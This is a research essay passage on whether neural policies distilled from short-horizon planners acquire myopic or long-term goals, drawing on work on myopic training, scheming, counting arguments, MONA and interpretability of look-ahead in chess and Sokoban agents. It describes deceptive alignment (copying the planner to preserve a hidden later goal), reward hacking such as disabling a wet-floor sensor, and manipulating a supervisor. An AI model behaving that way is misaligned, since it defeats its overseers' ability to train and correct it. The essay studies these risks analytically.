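The location of the policy's errors can show which planner it follows. In 100,000 recorded states, the planners disagree in 2,000, and the policy makes 3,000 errors when measured against the 3-step planner. If it follows the 3-step planner and its errors are spread evenly, about 60 of them will be in states where the planners disagree. If it follows the 30-step planner, nearly all of those 2,000 states will count as errors, and about 1,000 more errors will be elsewhere.

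The engineers can test this on a random sample of 1,000 states instead of running the slower planner on every state. The sample should contain about 20 states where the two planners disagree. Suppose each state has two possible actions and the policy departs from whichever planner it follows 3 per cent of the time. Each disagreement in which the policy takes the 3-step planner's action then multiplies the odds in favour of the shorter horizon by 0.97/0.03, or about 32. A few such states from different buildings would be convincing, but twenty views of the same junction would be little more evidence than one.

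A disagreement between planners also distinguishes only some horizons. At the cart's junction, a five-step planner still enters the shorter corridor because it can turn back before the water. Its total cost is 5 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 19, against 20 for the longer corridor. A six-step planner takes the longer corridor, at a cost of 21 against 23. This junction therefore distinguishes a horizon of 3 from one of 30, but not 3 from 5, or 6 from 30.

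The conclusion may change if the policy's cost can differ from the planner's. Suppose it can differ only in the penalty for wet floors. At the junction, the shorter corridor costs 15 plus the penalty and the longer one costs 21, so a policy with an unlimited horizon takes the shorter corridor if the penalty is below 6. In the earlier building, where the parcel is four steps ahead and the next spot is wet, driving straight on costs 6 plus the penalty and going round costs 15, so the same policy goes round only if the penalty is above 9. The three-step planner takes the shorter corridor and also goes round the wet spot. No single penalty lets a policy with an unlimited horizon do both, so a policy that copies both choices must give less weight to distant costs.

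This inference assumes that a wet floor carries the same penalty everywhere, which is another exclusion restriction, this time between two places. If the penalty could be smaller in long corridors, a far-sighted explanation would fit again. Abbring and Daljord mention a related result by other economists that assuming a particular mathematical form for utility can be enough to identify the discount factor. Nobody chose the form of a network's utility, so which explanation is more likely depends partly on what kind of goal training tends to produce.

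### Horizons that cut off and preferences that reverse

Most of these results assume exponential discounting, which weights future rewards by γ, γ², γ³ and so on. The cart's planner instead gives full weight to three steps and none to the rest. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) calls this bounded planning. It also covers hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. Psychologists and economists often find that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than exponential discounting does.

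Exponential discounting is the only kind that never makes an agent's preferences reverse just because time has passed. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent deciding whether to join a gym. Joining gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the step after that gives 30. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent joins. Once it has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it goes home without exercising.

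A naive agent makes the best plan from its present state and takes the first step without considering that it may later change the plan. The cart's planner is naive in this sense, so it can keep shuttling at the edge of the water. A sophisticated agent anticipates its later choices. In the gym example, it doesn't join, because it predicts that it wouldn't exercise.

Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited data on an agent with one kind of discounting is generally not enough to predict what an agent with the same reward and another kind would do. Several rewards fit the observed choices, and some of them lead to different choices under the new discounting. This happens in almost all environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, provided the two kinds of discounting give the next step different weights relative to the present. The 3-step and 30-step planners both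 give the next step full weight, so this theorem does not apply to them. A weaker theorem does apply, but it establishes only that the problem arises in some environments. Engineers who inferred a reward from a 3-step policy therefore could not safely use it to predict how a system with the same reward and a longer horizon would behave.

Preference reversals can be evidence about a policy's time horizon. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) studies people who discount every future period by an ordinary factor δ and multiply the whole future by an extra factor β. In theory, two suitable exclusion restrictions usually identify both factors. In simulations, the product βδ was easy to estimate precisely, but β and δ separately were not, because they play nearly interchangeable roles in the equations.

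An agent's preference between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one can reverse when both are moved further into the future. In a classic example by the economist Richard Thaler, people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Another sign of such reversals is a willingness to give up future options, as when someone locks away savings to avoid spending them later. Engineers could test a policy for reversals by offering it the same pair of outcomes after a short delay and after a long one, provided that its training had prepared it for both.

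### Comparing several horizons

Cao and colleagues prove that observing two agents with the same reward and different, known discount factors is usually enough to identify that reward, up to a constant that doesn't affect choices. Observing a single agent in two sufficiently different environments can also be enough. But both methods require knowing the discount factor, which for a distilled policy is usually part of what we want to find out.

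Yao and colleagues drop this requirement and try to infer the discount factors along with the shared reward. In a small test problem where experts had to weigh the size of a reward against the chance of getting it, the researchers tested discount factors from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. With two experts, every pair tested was compatible with some reward, and about 40 per cent of these rewards gave poor results on new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted, in this problem and in two others. Each additional expert adds an equation for every action in every state, but only one unknown value per state and one discount factor.

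The cart's engineers could distil planners that look 3, 10 and 30 steps ahead and apply the same method to the three resulting policies. The planners share a cost, but the policies may not share a reward, because each network could have acquired its own proxy. If no set of discount factors fitted all three policies, then either they do not share a reward or they do not maximise one in the way the method assumes.

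## Whether imitating a short-sighted planner favours short-sighted motives

Many time horizons can fit the same recordings, so the cart's engineers have to ask which ones training tends to produce. A policy that closely matches the three-step planner may share its short horizon, or it may pursue delivery however long that takes. It may also have a different goal and copy the planner only because copying serves that goal.

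### What the loss penalises

One reason to expect short-sighted motives is that the distillation loss penalises a policy for giving up something now for a later gain. At the junction, the three-step planner takes the shorter corridor, while a policy that accepts a longer route to avoid the water takes the other one. Because this action differs from the recorded one, training adjusts the policy's parameters towards the planner's choice, and it does so at every recorded junction of this kind.

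But the penalty comes from the planner's short horizon, not from the myopic loss. If the planner had an accurate critic, the same loss would penalise a policy that ignored everything after the third step. The myopic loss therefore pushes the policy towards whatever horizon the planner's choices reflect, in states where the horizon affects those choices.

Those states may be rare, and engineers may remove them without noticing. The three-step planner gets stuck whenever it enters a blocked corridor, so it never completes the delivery. Suppose this happens in 50 of 1,000 recorded runs, and the engineers discard those 50 because they don't want the policy to learn to shuttle back and forth. The other 950 may contain no state in which a planner with an unlimited horizon would have acted differently, in which case the engineers have removed the evidence of the planner's short-sightedness. The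 loss used to train Boyalakuntla and colleagues' wrench-fitting robot has a milder version of this effect, because it gives more weight to actions from episodes that turned out well.

### Actions that change nothing in the data

Training on fixed recordings also gives a policy no credit for the consequences of its actions. When the policy outputs a left turn in a recorded state, no cart moves. The next recorded state is the one the planner reached, whatever the policy did, so the policy can't lower its later losses by steering towards situations that are easier to copy. (This changes if the engineers let the policy drive and have the planner label the states it visits.)

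Such indifference would avoid a danger that Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger describe in *Open Problems in Myopia*, where an agent imitates a person badly now to make later imitation easier. An agent with a discount factor of zero, which they call "time-limited myopic", never does this. For example, it would not give someone a simple plan just because it could then more easily imitate that person carrying out the plan.

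The argument covers only one type of far-sightedness, caring about later imitation scores. It does not settle whether the policy cares about parcels 3 steps ahead or 30, because neither concern requires the policy to influence its training data.

The loss can also train a policy to prepare for later predictions. Some policies are transformers that read the recent history as a sequence and predict an action at each step. Their later predictions use the internal results of earlier steps, so errors at later steps also train the computation at earlier ones. If the network has limited capacity, it may learn to use some of it at one step to prepare for the next, making its current prediction less accurate. The loss still doesn't reward the policy for changing what happens in the building, because the recorded states stay the same.

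### Which horizon is easier to learn

A network has to work out the effects of three moves to act as the three-step planner does, but it may need to know the layout of the whole building to match a planner with an unlimited horizon. The three-move calculation is probably easier to learn.

The goal behind the longer calculation may nevertheless be simpler to describe. "Reach the parcel at the lowest cost" doesn't mention a number of steps, while the planner's own objective sets a limit of three. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, Joe Carlsmith argues that goals do not come with time limits by default. Making a system indifferent to later results takes extra work, and developers may not know how to do it. A system given five minutes for each maths problem may still care whether someone solves the problem after the five minutes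 are up.

The kind of simplicity that matters depends on how the network works. If it contains a description of a goal and searches for ways to reach it, leaving out the time limit makes the description shorter. If it consists of learned reactions to nearby walls and wet floors, it has no goal description to shorten, and a short horizon requires fewer reactions.

The cart's engineers could test which tendency is stronger by training several policies only on recordings of states in which the 3-step and 30-step planners choose the same action. Both horizons fit these recordings equally well, so what the policies do at a blocked junction would depend on which tendency is stronger in training. The engineers would again need the control with water in a nearer spot.

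Even a policy with a firm three-step limit might later look further ahead. Carlsmith points out that a system may measure time in units from its training environment, such as simulated steps, instead of minutes or days. If the engineers slow the cart from ten decisions a second to one a minute, a horizon of three steps grows from 0.3 seconds to three minutes. Carlsmith thinks uncertainty about which units a system uses makes its goals more likely to reach further into the future than its developers intended.

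### Far-sighted behaviour from short-sighted goals

Xu and Hubinger distinguish myopic training from "myopic cognition", which is close to myopic motivation. They say that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it, and that it is unclear exactly what myopic cognition is.

Xu and Hubinger's main example is an agent that can press a button to gain 1 point now and lose 10 points in the next episode. An agent that cares only about its current episode should press the button, but they give several reasons why it might not. One is that it may believe the agent in the previous episode reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, it can infer that its predecessor also pressed, which leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9 points, compared with 0 if neither presses.

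In another version, the 10-point penalty falls on every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it has reached. It expects to lose by pressing if it thinks the chance that it is past step 1,000 is more than 10 per cent. An agent might also simply have the goal of not pressing the button, which concerns only the present.

Xu and Hubinger note that every sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, as the identification theorems also imply. They think contrived goals are unlikely to matter in practice.

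Carlsmith describes a less contrived case. A user asks a system for a legal and ethical way to earn a billion dollars by the end of next year. The system cares only about the reward the user gives immediately after each suggestion. If the user can recognise good next steps, the system does best by suggesting steps that lead to the billion dollars. Similarly, a policy that cares only about matching the planner's present action will produce far-sighted choices if the planner is far-sighted.

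### The dispute over myopic training

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has argued against relying on myopic training to make AI systems safe. He defines it as training an agent to maximise only its reward at the next step. A supervisor gives each action an approval score, M(s,a), without waiting to see its consequences. Ngo says his definition can include imitation, where the score depends on how far the agent's action is from the supervisor's.

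To train an agent that does anything useful, the approval score has to include an estimate of later results. Suppose it equals the total reward that an agent can expect if it takes the action and then continues as well as possible. An ordinary reinforcement learner benefits from planning ahead because this helps it reach states with high reward. A myopically trained agent benefits from the same planning because it helps to work out which action will get the highest score. Ngo also shows that one can convert any approval score into a long-term reward:

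R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. An agent that maximises this reward in the long run chooses the same actions as one that maximises M at each step, provided neither can tamper with its training.

At the cart's junction, the three-step planner's scores would be −12 for the shorter corridor and −15 for the longer one. A network can learn to predict such scores by adding up three steps of costs. With a critic, the scores would be −25 and −21, and predicting them requires some information about the whole route. Scoring one action at a time therefore does not prevent the policy from acquiring foresight that the scores contain, but Ngo's argument gives no reason to expect it to acquire more than that.

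Rohin Shah, who led the work on *Goal Misgeneralization*, agreed with Ngo that myopic training need not lead to myopic cognition, and thought it wasn't particularly likely to in generally intelligent systems. He still defended myopic training, because he thought a small error in a reward can make a catastrophic outcome worth pursuing, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. He gave the example of a boat-racing agent that went in circles because this earned a high reward, though a person would not have approved of it.

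Ngo answered that a supervisor can train an agent to succeed at long-term tasks only by predicting the results of the agent's actions, so the supervisor will also approve of gaining power where this leads to good results. The supervisor might also be manipulated. Ngo imagined an agent writing a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book, which contains propaganda in favour of AI, and the predicted propaganda persuades it to give a higher score. Shah thought the supervisor might plausibly be more intelligent than the agent and able to give feedback in other ways.

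Some of Ngo's objections matter less when a planner supplies the labels. The planner predicts results as part of planning, so nobody has to judge them by hand. It also labels the recorded states without considering what the policy would do, so the policy has no way to manipulate it. Hubinger similarly said in the same discussion that nobody judges the results of an imitator's own action. Shah's defence also applies to distillation. If the cost function contains an error, the policy copies the planner's use of it, but the loss does not reward the policy for exploiting it further.

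Hubinger also argued that imitating an agent differs from pursuing that agent's goal, even if both produce the same loss, because an imitator copies the agent's quirks. The three-step planner's obvious quirk is shuttling at the edge of the water. If a policy does the same in an unfamiliar building, it may be imitating the planner or may share its short horizon. If it instead turns round and takes the dry corridor, it is more likely to have a longer horizon.

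### Long-term goals that training leaves alone

Carlsmith also gives a reason to expect short-term goals. He defines an episode as the period over which an action's consequences affect the updates to a system's parameters. Training does not directly push a system towards goals that reach beyond the episode, and it penalises such goals when they lead the system to sacrifice reward during the episode. For example, the maths system would get a low score if it spent its five minutes appealing for someone to solve the problem in the next century, even if the appeal made an eventual solution more likely.

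During training, a system may rarely have to choose between short-term and long-term gains. Carlsmith imagines one that learns to collect gold coins over all time because training offered few opportunities to trade coins now for coins later. Developers can create these opportunities and penalise the system when it chooses the later coins. Carlsmith considers this a reason for optimism as long as the system doesn't understand that it is in training. Once it does, it might take the immediate coins to avoid having its goal changed.

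When a policy is trained on fixed recordings, no consequence of its actions affects the updates, so under Carlsmith's definition even a concern for the next three steps reaches beyond the episode. Carlsmith also discusses a case closer to distillation, in which developers train a system on short tasks but reward actions they expect to have good long-term results. Training then directs the system's reasoning no further into the future than the developers look. For the cart, the planner makes these predictions, and it looks only three steps ahead.

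By this reasoning, a copy of a planner with a critic is more likely to acquire long-term goals than a copy of the three-step planner. Carlsmith thinks training on longer episodes makes goals that extend past the episode more likely, because the system gets more practice reasoning about distant consequences. He calls part of this view a "very hazy" intuition.

### Copying as a means to a later end

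A policy could also copy the planner because this helps it achieve something later. Hubinger and colleagues called the general case deceptive alignment, in which a system has a goal that lasts beyond training, understands that training will change its parameters if it performs badly, and therefore performs well until it can pursue that goal. A cart policy like this would take the planner's action at every recorded junction, so adding more blocked corridors to the recordings would not expose it.

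Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to this argument and five others that an advanced imitator would cause human extinction. They argue that an advanced imitator of people should imitate well, and that a system that gained total control over humanity would be a very poor imitation, because no human has ever done so.

One can make a similar case for copying the three-step planner, which never accepts a higher total cost over three steps for the sake of a later benefit, so a policy that did would be a poor copy. The argument does not extend to copying planners in general, since Cohen and Hutter regard long-term planning agents as a serious danger.

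One of the arguments Cohen and Hutter answer comes from David Krueger and resembles the point about missing time limits. Krueger argues that doing something optimally is often a simpler idea than doing it as a human would, so an imitator might learn to do it optimally. Cohen and Hutter reply that an advanced imitator should be able to tell the two apart and has to account for all of its training data. They doubt that anyone could assemble a dataset in which every human action is optimal, since people generally cannot recognise optimal actions. The cart's engineers, however, could easily produce an equivalent dataset by accident, because in buildings without blocked corridors the three-step planner's route is often also the best route overall.

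Cohen and Hutter argue against deceptive alignment on the grounds that the scheming part of the network, which they call a subagent, would need beliefs that imitation does not require. It would have to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth and that its present output affects its future parameters. But the subagent exists only because it helps the network predict accurately, and it could do that just as well if it treated the world it acts in as ending when the current computation ends.

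They also argue that training would gradually remove the subagent. To imitate well, the network must contain a part that works out what a human would do, and during training the subagent only approves that part's answer. As they put it, "A rock could do that." Training would therefore tend to replace the subagent with something simpler or use its parameters for something more helpful. The subagent could not prevent this, because doing anything other than approving the answer would increase the loss.

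Cohen and Hutter do not consider this second argument conclusive, partly because it depends on the network's design. The argument becomes more complicated, for instance, if the subagent shares parameters with the part of the network that imitates the planner. Their point about beliefs is also weaker for a policy built on a pretrained language model, which has already learned much about computers and how people train networks.

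Training might even lengthen a system's horizon, because a far-sighted system would have a reason to perform well. Carlsmith sees an obstacle to this, which is that training changes parameters in small steps and each step has to improve performance. He compares this to making tiny changes to the brain of someone who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny change seems likely to make him care mainly about the distant future. But Carlsmith does not rule out a gradual path in a network, because intuitions about spaces with so many dimensions are unreliable.

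### Counting possible goals

Carlsmith's report also discusses a counting argument for expecting training to produce a schemer, other things being equal. Many different long-term goals would give a system a reason to perform well in training, while a system without such a motive needs a fairly specific goal to get the same reward. In this sense, there are "more" scheming systems than honest ones that perform well.

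The same reasoning would make a short horizon look very unlikely for the cart. Only one of the 98 whole-number horizons from 3 to 100 steps matches the planner's three steps, so if all 98 were equally likely, the policy would have about a 1 per cent chance of sharing the planner's horizon. But if we instead divide the possibilities into "three steps" and "more than three", and treat these two as equally likely, the chance is 50 per cent.

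In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reject the counting argument partly because its result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. They also show that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ordinary learning. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that give the right answer to all 992 problems has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions fail on the other problems. The counting argument therefore implies that the network will fail on new problems, but such networks do generalise.

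They add that networks that fail in this way do exist. Other researchers produced some by rewarding networks for poor performance on data outside the training set. These networks were almost perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. The same kind of network scored 98.5 per cent on new data after ordinary training.

Carlsmith replied that he relies on a looser version of the argument, which he admits is not rigorous. Since many long-term goals would lead to good performance in training, he thinks one should give the possibility of such goals substantial weight until there is evidence about what training favours. Suppose Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and a single Indian one. Without knowing his tastes, one should give a high probability to his having eaten at a Chinese restaurant. Learning that he played golf last week, although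 the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, is little evidence about what he likes to eat.

Carlsmith similarly argues that good generalisation does not show that networks avoid long-term goals. A scheming system pursues the same goal during training and afterwards, so it isn't obviously a case of poor generalisation. He agrees that direct evidence about what training favours would matter much more than counting arguments.

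Belrose and Pope's evidence gives reason to expect that a policy will learn the three-step pattern if its recordings contain many varied blocked corridors, because networks are good at extending a pattern to new cases. The evidence is less helpful for predicting which pattern a policy will learn when two fit the recordings. For example, the coin-collecting agent that kept running to the right also generalised well, since it still avoided the obstacles in unfamiliar levels.

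### Far-sighted behaviour from an outer training loop

Engineers can also select for far-sighted behaviour without intending to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied this in a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. At each step, the agent either defects or cooperates, and its reward also depends on what it did one step earlier:

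| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected one step earlier | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated one step earlier | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains half a point immediately but loses a full point at the next step. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers trained agents with a discount factor of 0, so the agents should have learned to defect.

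With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies drawn from the best fifth. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward and discount factor had not changed. The inner training pushed each agent to defect, but the outer loop copied agents with high rewards, and agents that had been cooperating were more likely to have them. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made cooperation more common.

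A supervised version of the experiment is closer to distillation. A program predicts two random numbers that each average 0, so its best prediction is 0 for both. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them adds more than 0.25 to its expected squared error but makes the other perfectly predictable at the next step, which reduces the later error. Ordinary training kept the predictions near 0, but the outer loop again often led to far-sighted behaviour.

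Cooperation can persist without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, with a discount factor of 0. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so most of its rewards came from defecting after defecting (−0.5) or cooperating after cooperating (0). If an agent repeats its previous action a fraction p of the time, its average reward is 0.5 − p when it defects and p − 1 when it cooperates. At p = 0.75 both averages are −0.25, so cooperating looks as good as defecting, even though defecting always gives a higher reward at the current step.

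These results concern behaviour rather than motives. In the prisoner's dilemma with population-based training, each agent's policy was a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. The agent received no information about the game and could not predict anything. When such an agent cooperates, training has selected an action with good later outcomes, but nothing in the agent represents or values those outcomes.

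Moving the agents between copies of the environment at every step largely prevented the effect in these simple games, because a different agent then received the benefit of each cooperative choice. Even so, small populations with replacement at every step cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. The method did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made a recommendation program more accurate but also changed its users' interests faster.

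Training the cart's policy on fixed recordings prevents this effect, because the policy's actions don't change the recorded states. But the engineers may reintroduce it when they choose between finished policies. Suppose they distil the three-step planner 20 times with different settings and keep the policy that delivers the most parcels in trial runs. A perfect copy gets stuck in every blocked corridor, so a copy that mistakenly prefers the dry corridor delivers more parcels, and the engineers are likely to choose it. One choice among 20 policies is much weaker selection than repeated copying, but it still favours a longer effective horizon than the planner's.

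### Foresight from an overseer

Other researchers have used myopic training deliberately to limit what an agent learns. Farquhar and colleagues, in *MONA* (2025), want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several actions to set up a high reward that its designers did not intend. At each step, their method trains the agent to maximise only

r^I + r^A

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects. The agent can still learn far-sighted behaviour, but it learns this from the overseer's approval instead of from later rewards. The method still allows single-step reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues consider easier to address.

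Suppose the cart could spend one step disabling the sensor that registers wet floors, which loses 1 point but avoids a 10-point penalty for driving through water three steps later. Training on total reward would favour this trick, because it gains 10 − 1 = 9 points. Under the method in *MONA*, the later saving doesn't count towards the earlier action. If the overseer sees no benefit in disabling the sensor and gives no approval for it, the action just loses 1 point. Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent has no reason to learn opaque strategies like this, since they bring no extra reward or approval and probably have added drawbacks.

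In distillation, the planner rather than an overseer supplies the foresight, and training doesn't reward the policy for multi-step tricks that the planner doesn't use. But this argument is about what training rewards, and a drop in reward hacking would be evidence about behaviour. An agent could stop hacking its reward and still have a long-term goal, as long as that goal led it to take the actions that the overseer approved during training.

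## Whether a distilled network contains a goal at all

Asking whether a policy's motives are short-sighted assumes that it has motives. The cart's policy might contain only a large set of habits, such as turning away from cones and slowing down near lamps. Whether such a network has a goal depends on what "goal" means, and the word has at least three possible meanings.

On the predictive reading, a policy has a goal if assuming one is the best way to predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, and Langosco and colleagues' test of agents against devices relies on the same idea. On the outcome reading, a policy has a goal if its network represents the results of possible actions and chooses actions based on those results. On the patchwork reading, the weights hold several tendencies that different situations trigger, and no single aim unites them.

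Suppose a lamp hangs in an empty corner behind a row of shelves, and the only route to it first leads away from it. No training building required such a detour. If the policy predicts outcomes and ranks them by distance from the lamp, it should find the detour, provided its predictions are good enough. If it is a patchwork, it may drive up to the shelves and stop, or a habit of following walls may happen to take it round. On the predictive reading, we extend whichever goal has fitted best so far, so we would also expect the detour, but this reading doesn't explain why the pattern should hold.

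A policy can fit more than one reading. Its habits might be so well coordinated that "it seeks lamps" predicts nearly everything it does.

The argument that distillation leaves the policy's goal open doesn't depend on any of the three readings, since its premises concern whatever in the network determines the action. Goal misgeneralization requires only the predictive reading, because a cart that steers competently to the wrong place causes the same trouble whatever is inside it. Deceptive alignment requires the outcome reading, since the policy would have to represent a later result and copy the planner to bring it about. A pure patchwork counts as myopic by definition, even if it reproduces the choices of a very far-sighted planner, because it gives no weight to any outcome, near or far.

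### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the internals of one distilled planner in detail to find out whether it works out future moves during the single pass in which it picks a move. The planner was a policy network from Leela Chess Zero, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, that had learned from the results of tree searches.

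They collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. Each puzzle has one winning first move, a best reply by the opponent, and a follow-up, which they call the third move. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so they could change the numbers for one square at a time. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, copied one square's numbers from the altered run into the original run, and measured how much less likely the correct first move became. This method is called activation patching.

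In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, had an average effect of only 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. They also trained a probe, a small model that reads information from a network's activity. It identified the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, against 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The patching results show that the network uses the information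 the probe found.

This supports Ngo's point that foresight in the labels can produce foresight in the policy. But Jenner and colleagues examined only the winning line in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares different lines.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves and found weaker but detectable signs of both. He also examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines of play. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely, as one would expect if the network weighs the lines against each other.

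The look-ahead mechanism varied with the type of position. The component Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when checkmate was near, while another was more active in positions without a mate. Cruz could not determine whether the network plans or has learned sophisticated pattern matching. Look-ahead might be one of several separate tendencies, triggered by only some positions.

### Solutions that the network discards

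Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same Leela network often does not choose its moves by the consequences it has worked out. They applied its final, move-choosing stage to the activity of earlier layers to see which move the network would have played had it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer gave the winning move, but the final output was a different one.

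They selected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and repeated the look-ahead tests on them. The network still represented the third move, which still affected the probability of the correct first move. The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning. In 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose.

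Most of the discarded solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safety. To measure this, they calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change features such as the safety of the player's own king, using hand-written scoring terms from an old version of Stockfish. The later layers increasingly favoured protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. When the researchers pushed the network's activity in the opposite direction just before the last layer, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

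The researchers ran the original planner, whose search had supplied the training targets, on the forgotten puzzles. It gave an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits to the correct move, so its targets would have taught the network to play the sacrifice. But such positions probably never came up in training. Of all the chess results, this one comes closest to showing a distilled policy with a criterion of its own.

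"Play safe" is less clearly a proxy goal. It fits part of the definition, because safe moves usually agree with the search in ordinary games and disagree with it in these puzzles. The last layer also improves play overall. In a tournament between the layers, the full network was rated 2268, and the version that stopped one layer earlier was rated 1670. But Sandmann and colleagues measured safety one move at a time, so they did not show that the network pursues safety over a whole game.

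The steering experiment has a second possible explanation. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same push let the network solve 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved before. The push evidently makes the network more aggressive, which would help in puzzles full of sacrifices even if a preference for safety had not caused the forgetting. Pushing in random directions helped much less, so the direction matters, but Sandmann and colleagues have not identified how the network implements the preference.

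The patchwork reading fits these results well. Look-ahead and a bias towards safe moves both influence the final choice, and in unusual positions the bias can override the look-ahead.

### Plans in Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. Pushing a box into a corner can make the level unsolvable, so it helps to plan ahead. Several groups have studied agents that learned the game from reward, without being given a world model or a planner to copy. Researchers understand how these agents work better than they understand any chess network, although the agents are not distilled policies.

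Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent replaced routes that turned out to be blocked.

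To test whether these plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which a box could take a short or a long route. They added the pattern for "no box will leave this square" along the short route and the pattern for the first push of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they altered. With random patterns of similar strength, it did so in 4 to 32 per cent.

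Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, examined an agent of the same design on harder levels. Their probe predicted over 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. The agent tended to walk in circles early in a level, although it lost 0.1 points with each step. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty, those agents replaced many of the circles with waiting. Training had thus produced behaviour that gives up a little reward to improve the agent's plan.

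Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which generates several plans and selects the one with the highest predicted value. They looked in the network for a record of each plan's value and found none, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced how the network builds its plans in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board, and 59 of them store paths. Erasing what these 59 had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent.

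Planning starts at the boxes and targets, where the network activates short path segments. Learned weights then extend each segment a few squares at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase its last steps so another route can emerge. If there are two routes for the same box, the more active one suppresses the other.

### What the search is for

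A network can relearn how to search without acquiring a different criterion from the planner's. The cart's policy might contain a good model of the building and a procedure for finding routes, and that procedure could take the cart to the parcel or to the lamp, depending only on how the policy ranks the routes. Evidence that a policy looks ahead therefore does not show what the look-ahead is for. In Bush and colleagues' experiment, the altered agent took a longer route but still pushed the box to a target.

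Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) examined how their agent ranks routes. They describe the agent as a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that itself searches for ways to meet an objective. The training reward subtracts 0.1 per step, so a longer path earns less reward, but the activity in the path channels does not reflect this penalty. The agent usually takes the shorter route anyway, because path segments grow at a limited speed and the shorter route tends to connect first. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

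The reward contained a penalty that the network's ranking lacks, but a race between growing paths leads to the same choices in ordinary levels. Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference benign. It is a small example of how a criterion can match the intended one in training without containing all its terms.

Whether this ranking amounts to a goal is debatable. The 2024 study found no values for plans, and the later one reports only that the path activity resembles a value function. The network represents where the boxes will go and selects actions accordingly, which largely satisfies the outcome reading. But its preference for short routes comes from how fast paths grow, not from comparing their lengths.

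Researchers can also look for a network's target instead of its plan. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and others found and altered a maze-solving network's internal representation of a target. This result bears more directly on the criterion than a decoded route does, because it concerns where the agent is heading. It doesn't show which property makes something a target. If an agent always found its target in the same kind of place, experimenters would still have to separate the object from the place, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin.

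### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

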